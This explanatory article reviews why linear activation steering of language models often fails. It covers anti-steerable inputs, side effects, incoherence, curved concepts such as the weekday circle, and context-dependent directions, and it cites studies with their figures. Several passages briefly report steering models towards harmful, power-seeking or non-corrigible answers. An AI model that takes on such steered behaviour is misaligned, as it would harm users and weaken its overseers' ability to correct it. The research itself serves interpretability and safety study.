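# Why linear activation steering fails: the candidate mechanisms

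## How activation steering works and how it fails

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it or altering its weights. While the model runs, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. This shifts the output towards, for example, more refusals or less flattery. The technique needs little data, and a single number sets its strength. However, it often fails, and it does so in several ways.

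### Where the vector goes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in a small model such as Llama 2 7B. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. The vector as the layers update it, from first to last, is called the residual stream.

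Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings information into a token's activation from the tokens before it. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on one token at a time. Each block takes a copy of the activation, rescales it to a standard size with layer normalization (most recent models use a variant called RMSNorm), computes an output from it, and adds that output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the activation once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix that turns the activation into one score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

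Because the blocks only ever add, a vector that someone inserts at layer 13 stays in the sum for all the later layers, unless a later block happens to add something that cancels it. Steering relies on this. If h is the activation at the chosen layer, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α should push the behaviour the other way.

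The usual way to get v is a difference of means: the mean activation on examples with the concept, minus the mean activation on examples without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave this recipe its standard form, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They start from multiple-choice questions. One of these proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether it consents. They make two copies of the prompt, one ending in the letter for "yes" and one in the letter for "no", and record the activation at that last letter in each. (Thanks to attention, the last token carries information from everything before it.) With N such questions x, target answers y⁺ and opposite answers y⁻, and with a(·) for the activation at the chosen layer,

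v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].

The two copies differ only in the final letter, so anything unrelated to the behaviour should largely cancel. Panickssery and colleagues then add αv at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every position.

A toy case with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose the examples with the concept give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the examples without it give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). Suppose also that a new input has h = (1, 2), that no layers follow, and that the first number is the logit for "Yes" and the second the logit for "No". Without steering, "No" leads by 1. With α = 1, the activation becomes (4, 3) and "Yes" leads by 1. With α = 2, it becomes (7, 4) and "Yes" leads by 3. Each unit of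 α moves the gap by 2, whatever the value of h. In a real model, a dozen or more layers come between the addition and the logits, and it is far from obvious that the gap still changes so regularly.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into many sparse, often interpretable features called latents, each with its own direction. SAE latents steered poorly in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought their performance close to that of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, by using supervision to select and label the latents.

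### Four ways to fail

"Steering failed" can mean four different things.

- The vector has no effect: the behaviour barely moves at any usable strength.
- The vector has the opposite effect on some inputs. Researchers call such inputs anti-steerable.
- The target behaviour moves as intended, but so do other behaviours that nobody meant to touch.
- The text becomes incoherent.

These failures are easy to confuse, especially in averages. A vector that raises flattery by two points on half the inputs and lowers it by two points on the other half has an average effect of zero, just like a vector that does nothing. A falling score for the target behaviour at high steering strength may only mean the model has stopped producing sentences.

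### Variation between datasets and inputs

The paper that introduced CAA contains a small failure. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the steering vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and from 0.54 to 0.78 for hallucination. For sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree), it lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector also lowered it, to 0.56. This case is weak evidence because the test had only 50 questions and used layer 13, while layers 14 and 15 usually worked best in that model.

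Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study systematically how the effect varies from input to input. They ran CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality traits and attitudes, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the opposite answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. A positive slope means the vector works, and a negative slope means the input is anti-steerable.

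Steerability varied widely on every dataset, and the range always included negative values. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. For many behaviours, the median input hardly responded. Part of the variation arose because steering worked better for some target answers than others ("A" or "B", "Yes" or "No"), even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors. This accounted for much of the variance on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

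Largely the same datasets were steerable in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends more on the dataset or the concept than on quirks of one model. Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, inserting instructions for or against the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the plain prompts mostly still worked, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but on average they worked less well. They tended to transfer worst between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it does not normally do.

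This evidence comes from only two models and one-token answers, but the central finding has held up. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, trying seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vector. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. But about a third of all samples moved the wrong way, from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. The vectors worked best where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

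### Other models, methods and wordings

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of building v on eight behaviours in six models, and held each method to one calibrated strength, as someone deploying it would have to. On the hallucination questions, CAA raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.72 to 0.88 in Gemma-7B, but left it at 0.58 in Llama-2-13B-Chat. Panickssery and colleagues had reported one of their larger gains for the same behaviour in that 13B model. The results may differ only because the two studies used different measures (accuracy here, average probability there) and chose the strength differently, but a gain that depends on such choices is fragile. A role-playing preamble in the prompt also reduced CAA's gain in the 7B model, where the score used for calibration fell from 0.78 to 0.67.

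*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of models, covering up to 36 from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It does not test CAA. The closest method it tests is the function vector, which sums the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. Adding that sum to the activation should make the model do the task without examples in the prompt. With default settings, function vectors achieved 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised that share to 52%, but in about a quarter of the combinations even the best setting did not reach half of the five-example accuracy. Task vectors, which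 replace the activation instead of adding to it, reached the 90% mark in 35% of combinations. A third method, DoLa, compares token probabilities between layers to favour factual answers, and does not add a vector. It helped the Llama 1 model on which its inventors had reported results, helped Pythia on one of two benchmarks, and did little for most of the other models.

Small changes in wording can also disrupt steering. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested five models on six persona datasets. They used three attack programs to rewrite the questions by swapping in synonyms, altering characters or replacing words with a language model's guesses, while keeping the meaning close to the original. Their main result was that the steered model's probability for the target answer fell to about 0.25 or less. That figure is weak evidence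 about steering because the attack searches for wordings that lower this same probability and stops once it falls below 0.3. The attack can also reach that threshold by changing the model's own answer without changing the vector's effect.

A better measure is the share of inputs on which steering still pushes in the intended direction after the rewrite. For difference-of-means vectors on the conscientiousness questions, that share fell from 0.97 to 0.52 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.90 to 0.41 in Qwen3-14B. It stayed at about 0.50 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but this doesn't show robustness, because the vector already pushed the wrong way on half of the clean inputs. A program searched for these worst-case rewrites, so ordinary typos presumably do less harm.

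### Side effects and broken text

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and had another model score every output on all 67. Only 52, 52 and 47 of the vectors, respectively, reliably moved their own behaviour in the intended direction. These vectors also changed many other behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

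Ong and colleagues found these side effects at steering strengths that did not make the text degenerate. Stronger steering does degrade the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that as strength increases, expression of the target trait rises to a peak and then falls, while coherence and relevance fall throughout. On a scale of 0 to 100, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, though the steering average covers all trials, probably including strengths well past the peak. Results also varied by the kind of behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

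Coherence can collapse quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test that added difference-of-means vectors to layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B to try to produce harmful answers. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one was harmful. At strength 3, 63 were coherent, and at strength 5, only 4 were.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including four prompting or fine-tuning baselines, on 15 measures in two Gemma-2 models. Every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt also did more damage elsewhere. Plain difference of means did poorly. At its best setting in the 2B model, it raised concept expression by 0.31 on a two-point scale but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The prompt raised concept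 expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference-of-means vector had the same effect on the concept, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent generally did better, and some expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did. The Gemma-2 models are old and small, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

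### What has to be true for steering to work

In the toy example steering could hardly go wrong, because the example took for granted everything that is uncertain in a real model. For h + αv to change behaviour reliably and in proportion to α, a whole chain of premises has to hold:

1. The concept corresponds to one straight direction in the space of activations.
2. That direction is the same, or nearly so, for all the inputs on which someone wants to steer.
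3. The shifted activation is still one that the later layers can process.
4. Layer normalization passes the shift on in proportion to its size.
5. The later attention and MLP blocks and the unembedding make use of the shift.
6. The later layers neither absorb the shift nor undo it.

Each proposed explanation for steering failure denies one of these premises. For example, Braun (2025) denies premise 1 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributing failure to the use of a straight line to approximate a concept that is often nonlinear. The kind of failure alone seldom shows which premise is false. A vector that has no effect may not match any real concept, but it may equally well point in the right direction and lose its effect in normalization, or go unused or be canceled by later layers.

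## Concepts that a single straight direction cannot capture

Braun attributes steering failures to using a straight line to approximate a nonlinear concept. This explanation covers two situations. In the first, which has much better evidence, the values of a concept lie along a curve, as the days of the week do in several models. In the second, two classes of input differ but have equal mean activations, so subtracting one mean from the other gives a zero vector.

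### Linear, curved and nonlinearly encoded concepts

Let z be the value of a concept on some input, such as how polite the text is or which day it mentions, and let r be everything else in the activation.

- In a linear representation, h = r + zv. Adding αv turns z into z + α on every input and leaves r alone. This is the case that steering assumes.
- In a curved representation, h = r + f(z), where f(z) moves along a circle or another curve as z changes. The step from one value to the next points in a different direction at each z, so no fixed v makes that step everywhere.
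- In a nonlinearly encoded concept, the two classes have different distributions of activations but the same mean. The difference of means is zero, and h + αv is just h.

A circular concept is still linear in one sense, because a circle fits in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, accept that sense and call such a concept nonlinear only because it needs more than one dimension.

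Steering can still work for some concepts that need several dimensions. Location needs two, but latitude and longitude vary more or less independently, so each can have its own vector. Dog breeds need many, but a text about one breed is usually not about another, so each breed can also have its own vector. Engels and colleagues call a concept irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other.

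### Seven days on a circle

Put Monday on a circle of radius 1 at angle 0, and each following day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round. Day k (with Monday as 0) then has the coordinates

p_k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Suppose someone wants a steering vector for "one day later" and averages the seven differences between a day and the next. Their sum is

(Tue − Mon) + (Wed − Tue) + … + (Mon − Sun) = 0.

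Each day is added once and subtracted once, so the seven difference vectors have a mean of exactly zero, although each has length 0.87. The same is true of any closed loop, so the result holds even though real models space the days unevenly.

Using only one of the seven vectors does not help much. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). The table shows the result of adding it to each day, assuming the model reads the result as the day closest in angle.

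| Starting day | Day after adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector | Distance from the centre | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 1.00 | one day later |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 1.58 | one day later |
| Wednesday | Wednesday | 1.86 | none |
| Thursday | Thursday | 1.76 | none |
| Friday | Thursday | 1.32 | one day earlier |
| Saturday | Friday | 0.63 | one day earlier |
| Sunday | Monday | 0.25 | one day later |

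A single vector therefore works on three inputs, does nothing on two and has the opposite effect on two, even if nothing else in the model goes wrong.

Intermediate strengths are also a problem. Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday takes Monday to Thursday at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 the activation is halfway along the straight line between them, only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.81 away. A path along the circle would have passed through both.

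Steering towards one chosen day is easier. Thursday minus the mean of the other six days is a vector from the centre towards Thursday, and adding it at strength 2 brings all seven days closest in angle to Thursday. However, they overshoot, ending up between 1.5 and 3.3 from the centre. A fixed vector can therefore steer a curved concept towards "Thursday", even though none can represent "later".

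### When the class means coincide

Suppose a model represents the truth of two statements on two separate axes, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The concept to steer is whether the two truth values differ. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two facts, the simplest case of parity. The inputs where the values match, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have mean (0, 0), and so do the inputs where they differ, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The difference of means is therefore zero, even though the four points are easy to tell apart.

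Other linear methods would not find the concept either. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, defines activations h as linearly guarding a concept if no linear formula b + Wh predicts it better than the best constant prediction, under any convex measure of error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this holds exactly when the class means are equal, and that a small neural network may still recover the concept. So when the means are equal, a linear classifier trained to supply a steering vector would do no better than guessing from the class frequencies.

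The product of the two coordinates is +1 when the statements agree and −1 when they disagree. Adding a small vector (s, t) to (1, 1) changes the product by about s + t, while adding it to (−1, −1) changes it by about −(s + t), so the same vector moves one input toward disagreement and the other away from it. A large vector such as (2, −2) does turn all four inputs into disagreements, but only by marking the first statement true and the second false every time. Anything else in the model that depends on whether either statement is true would also change.

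This difficulty may also affect only a few layers. If a later MLP block computes whether the statements disagree and writes the answer along a separate direction, the concept is linear from that block onward.

Probably few of the behaviours people try to steer take this form. If the two means were equal, a difference-of-means vector would contain only sampling noise. But difference-of-means vectors had a positive effect on average in tests by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, so the means must usually differ, at least in those datasets.

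### Circles inside language models

Engels and colleagues found circular concepts by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months lay on circles in calendar order. The years of the twentieth century also lay on a circle in order in GPT-2.

They then tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a question about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried 100 angles at distances of 0 to 2 from the circle's center. The results suggested that the model uses the angle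 to determine the day, which supports the assumption behind the table above.

However, the search found few other interpretable concepts of this kind, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them. A model can also store values on a circle without calculating on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The two findings are compatible if the model reads the starting month from the circle and does the addition elsewhere.

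### Steering along the curve

If curvature makes straight steering fail, steering along the curve should work better. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using addition questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) Working at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations of all prompts that shared an answer, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages in the answers' natural order. They steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages.

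On the curved path, probability shifted from each value to its neighbour, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. For each steered output p they took the nearest point q on that curve and computed the Bhattacharyya distance,

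D = −log Σ √(p_i q_i),

which is zero when p and q are identical. Adding up D along the path gives a score, and a low score means natural output. For weekdays the straight path scored 0.93 and the curved path 0.34. Over the four tasks, the curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average.

The reverse experiment started from a straight path and used an optimizer to change the activations until the outputs followed the natural sequence. The path bent towards the fitted curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the optimized path, compared with 42% for a straight line. For letters, the figures were 78% and 23%. This is good evidence that natural intermediate outputs require a curved path in these tasks.

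*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a related side effect in a model whose predictions followed a normal distribution. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for distributions centred on 700 and on 300. Steering along this vector from 300 moved the centre to 500 but also made the distribution much wider. Steering along the curve instead moved the centre and kept the width close to the original.

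The main comparison by Wurgaft and colleagues has a flaw. For the straight path, they replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation with a point on the line, whereas for the curved path they replaced only the 64 components along which activations vary most and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the damage on the straight path may therefore come from overwriting those remaining components. The score also measures the intermediate steps, but someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" may care only about the last one.

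### Learning the curve without labels

Fitting the curve in this way requires knowing the correct answer to every prompt and the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. It trains a network to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the distance between the model's two output distributions. It then steers along the path where the code changes least in total. The method still needs a fixed list of relevant tokens, such as the days of the week.

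The table gives the naturalness scores from both studies. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a study.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight | Same study: labelled curve | Oozeer and colleagues: straight | Same study: labelled curve | Same study: learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
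| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned curve gave by far the most natural outputs on weekdays and months, and the least natural on letters and ages. It moved the model more strongly than the other two paths on every task. On ages, the target ended with a probability of 0.78, against 0.14 for the other two. But this comparison is also uneven, in the opposite way to the earlier one, because the learned curve replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation and the other two paths replaced only 64 components. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their learned curves to the same 64 components on weekdays and months, the curves had no more effect than the straight line. The advantage may therefore come from changing more of the activation rather than from the shape of the path.

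The straight and labelled paths, by contrast, changed the same 64 components, and the curve's advantage almost disappeared. The weekday result is weak evidence, because both paths ended on the target day for only 29% of pairs, and a path that hardly changes the model's output will look natural whatever its shape. For months and ages, both paths always ended on the target, though with a probability of only 0.13 to 0.14, and the straight path scored slightly better. This is some evidence against curvature as the main problem.

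### Are there values between the days?

It is also unclear what a smooth path around the weekday circle passes through between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama-3.1-8B around this circle at layers 2 and 28. At layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as in the earlier study. At layer 2, it hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

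Gupta and colleagues found no meaning for the points between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had observed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess about a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than towards the other possible day.

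So the days seem to be seven separate points that happen to lie in a ring. The worked example still holds, since it uses only those points. But we have little reason to consider an output from halfway between two days correct, which weakens the case for judging a steering method by how smoothly it passes through the points in between.

In the same experiments, straight steering did work for time of day, which had looked like part of a curved concept. Gupta and colleagues found a direction outside the plane of the circle that separates "late" from "early". A push along it, no larger than the one that had failed along the circle, moved the predicted departure 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

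### From weekdays to character traits

Most people who steer models want to change traits such as honesty or flattery, and straight vectors often do this well, as Bas and Novak found for personality traits. Even a curved trait would behave almost like a linear one if it covered only a small arc, because a short enough step along a curve is nearly straight. On a weekday circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle itself, while the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

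Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal or sycophancy, and they say it is unclear whether their approach extends to these behaviors. Weekdays have a known order, and the model's answer contains the name of the day. Honesty has neither property, so it is hard to know which points a curve should go through.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) avoids this problem by fitting the curvature from examples with and without the trait. The method gives each activation new coordinates, built from squares, cubes and products of the original ones, and takes the difference of means. It then makes the step in those coordinates and translates the result back into an ordinary activation. This could in principle also handle the two-statement example, because the product of the two facts has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

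In artificial data with adjustable curvature, the curved method did about as well as straight steering when the curvature was low, and much better when it was high. Results in two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, were mixed. On multiple-choice questions, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for straight steering. On free-form text, it had the larger effect in three comparisons and the smaller effect in four, with one tie. Rudeness in Llama rose by 26 points out of 100 with the curved method and 86 with straight steering, but in Phi it rose by 100 with the curved method and 61 with straight steering. If the shape of the concept decided the outcome, one would expect more agreement between question formats, although the two models may also represent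 rudeness differently.

The multiple-choice gains are also inconclusive, because part of them might come from a larger change to the activation. Raval and colleagues set the strength in the new coordinates, so the change to the activation varies from input to input and may not match the change the straight vector makes.

A decisive test of whether curvature makes linear steering fail has to apply one fixed vector to many inputs with different values of the concept. On any single input, the straight vector from the start of the curved path to its end has exactly the same effect as the path. A fixed vector could also fail across inputs because the right direction depends on other features of the input, so the inputs should differ in the value of the concept and in as little else as possible. Both methods should change the same components of the activation by the same amount, and an optimizer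 should search for the best straight vector, since the difference of means may not find it. If the curved path then produces the intended behaviour and every straight vector of that size fails, curvature is the cause.

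## Steering directions that differ from one input to the next

A fixed steering vector can fail even if the concept is linear on every input, because the concept's direction may depend on what else the input contains, which is called context dependence. For example, a model might represent politeness along one direction in an English email and along another in a comment on someone's code. A steering vector built from both kinds of text averages the two directions and may not work well in either context.

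With context dependence, the activation is h = r + z·d(r), where z is again the value of the concept and r is the rest of the activation. The direction d therefore changes with r, whereas on a curve it changes with z. One can distinguish the two by comparing the same step, such as from neutral to polite, across several topics. If the direction of that step differs between topics, curvature is not the reason for the difference.

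Estimating a steering direction from too few examples can cause a similar-looking failure. One direction may suit every input, but the average of a small sample is too noisy to match it. More examples reduce this noise, but if the right direction depends on context, the average will still be wrong for some inputs.

### Three inputs and their average

Suppose that three inputs each have a best direction of length 1, two of them at 0 degrees and one at 150 degrees:

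d₁ = d₂ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (−0.866, 0.5).

Their mean is v = (0.378, 0.167), which has length 0.413 and points at about 24 degrees. The table compares each direction with v. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

| Input | Own best direction | Cosine with v | Movement along its own direction when v is added |
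|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.915 | +0.378 |
| 2 | 0° | 0.915 | +0.378 |
| 3 | 150° | −0.591 | −0.244 |

The third input moves backwards. It is anti-steerable, although the concept is straight on each input and the average contains no noise.

For unit vectors, the length of the mean always equals the average cosine with it. The cosine of dᵢ with v is dᵢ·v/|v|. Averaging over the inputs turns dᵢ into v, which gives

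v·v/|v| = |v|.

Here, (0.915 + 0.915 − 0.591)/3 = 0.413. The length of the mean therefore shows how much the directions agree rather than cancel.

The average movement along the inputs' own directions is v·v = |v|², which cannot be negative and is 0.17 here. This would explain why, in Braun and colleagues' tests, every kind of vector helped on average even though many inputs moved the wrong way.

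The length of the mean also determines how many examples a vector needs. The average of N randomly chosen unit vectors has an expected squared distance of (1 − |v|²)/N from the true mean v. If |v| is 0.25, a vector built from ten examples has a cosine of only about 0.63 with the true mean, compared with about 0.97 for 250 examples. Braun found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, vectors from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. The main experiments used 250 pairs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain their steering failures.

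Noise matters in smaller samples. When Bas and Novak steered towards a vegan persona, steering vectors computed from few examples worked best at low strength, while vectors computed from more examples kept improving as the strength rose.

### Agreement and separability across 36 behaviours

Nobody can directly observe the best steering direction for an input, so Braun and colleagues used each question's activation difference as a proxy. The mean of these differences is the CAA steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the differences and this vector. They measured it at layer 13 for each of their 36 datasets and tested each vector on 500 further questions.

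Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the six most steerable datasets, the individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction as the steering vector, but in the six least steerable, many were scattered or nearly perpendicular to it.

Braun found that a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, this ratio is one divided by their average cosine with the steering vector. The average cosine would then be below 0.25 in the least steerable datasets and about 0.5 in the most steerable, where a typical difference would still be about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

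The second predictor is separability. Draw a line through the two class means and project every activation onto it. The discriminability index is the distance between the projected means, divided by the spread within the classes:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)).

For two normally distributed classes with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of activations when d′ is 4, and 31% when d′ is 1. Datasets with a higher d′ were more reliably steerable. This makes sense because, if the classes overlap, shifting one class's mean to the other's leaves many activations on the wrong side of the threshold.

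Braun also projected the activations onto lines that standard classifiers had learned. On these lines, even the poorly steerable classes hardly overlapped. But the classifiers had learned from the same 1,000 activations on which Braun measured the overlap, and in 4,096 dimensions almost any 1,000 points separate perfectly along some line, however one labels them. The small overlap is therefore not evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly along some other direction.

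A different explanation for unreliable steering is that inputs agree on the direction but need pushes of very different sizes. The data do not support it. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones. (The size of the whole activation also varies from token to token, but that matters for layer normalization, not here.)

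Braun concludes that the reliability of steering depends on how the model represents the behaviour, and that the wording of the prompts used to produce the vectors matters little. The seven prompt types combined up to three elements: an answer letter already in place, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour but from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations across datasets exceeded 0.8.

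The effects on individual inputs were much less consistent, and between some pairs of prompt types they were negatively correlated. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector, as one would expect if each input had its own direction and the vectors pointed different ways.

### Is disagreement the cause?

Directional agreement takes little compute to measure before steering, and a low value is a useful warning that steering may be unreliable, at least in this model. But a correlation across 36 datasets cannot show that disagreement causes steering to fail. Braun acknowledges this and suggests that a coherent linear representation, where one exists, produces both high agreement and reliable steering.

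Activation differences can agree poorly with the steering vector even when one direction works on every input, because each difference contains more than the behaviour. The two copies of a question end in different letters, so their difference also contains the difference between "A" and "B", with a sign that depends on which letter was the target. Let u be a direction for the behaviour that works on every input, and w a perpendicular direction for the letter, both of length 1. Suppose half the differences are u + 2w and half are u − 2w. The steering vector is their mean, which is exactly u, but the cosine between each difference and u is only 1/√5, or 0.45, about the same as in Braun's best datasets.

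Braun's comparison of prompts comes close to testing whether disagreement between the differences causes steering to fail. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts raised directional agreement considerably. For most datasets, a vector from ten pairs of instruction prompts without an answer letter had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. If disagreement were the cause, higher agreement should have improved steering. It did not, and between 29% and 43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type, still moved the wrong way.

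This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that agreement among the training differences is a symptom and not the cause. The pairs in a dataset share the wording of the instruction, which may explain some of the extra agreement. The test questions also had the plain format of the original prompts, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.

Raval and colleagues took the activations for non-corrigible answers from one dataset in a small Llama 3.2 model, sorted them into clusters, and built a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the overall vector. The clusters may differ in topic or in how strongly they express the behaviour, so the differences in direction could reflect context dependence or curvature. More importantly, adapting the direction to each input did not improve steering. On the same behaviour and model, their adaptive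 method raised the probability of the corrigible answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 21 for a single fixed vector.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose an explanation for why the same vector can work on one input and fail on another. They still assume that each concept has one fixed direction, but not that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a push along one also pushes along those that overlap with it.

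The argument then goes as follows.

1. Take an input with activation r, and let r_c be the activation for a fluent output that expresses the target concept. The difference v_d = r_c − r is the ideal change for this input, and its direction is the axis.
2. This difference is a sum of contributions from the target concept and many other concepts.
3. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts add up to zero, because v_d has no component perpendicular to itself.
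4. The normal plane is a two-dimensional plane perpendicular to the axis. The target concept's perpendicular part gives its first direction, and the main perpendicular direction of the other concepts gives its second.
5. A real steering vector comes from many inputs, so it deviates from the axis of any one of them. The angle of this deviation within the plane is its phase. In a sensitive sector, the deviation leans towards the target concept, which then appears early. In the other sectors it leans towards competing concepts, and the target appears late or not at all.

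An axis with a circle of phases around it makes a cylinder, hence the name.

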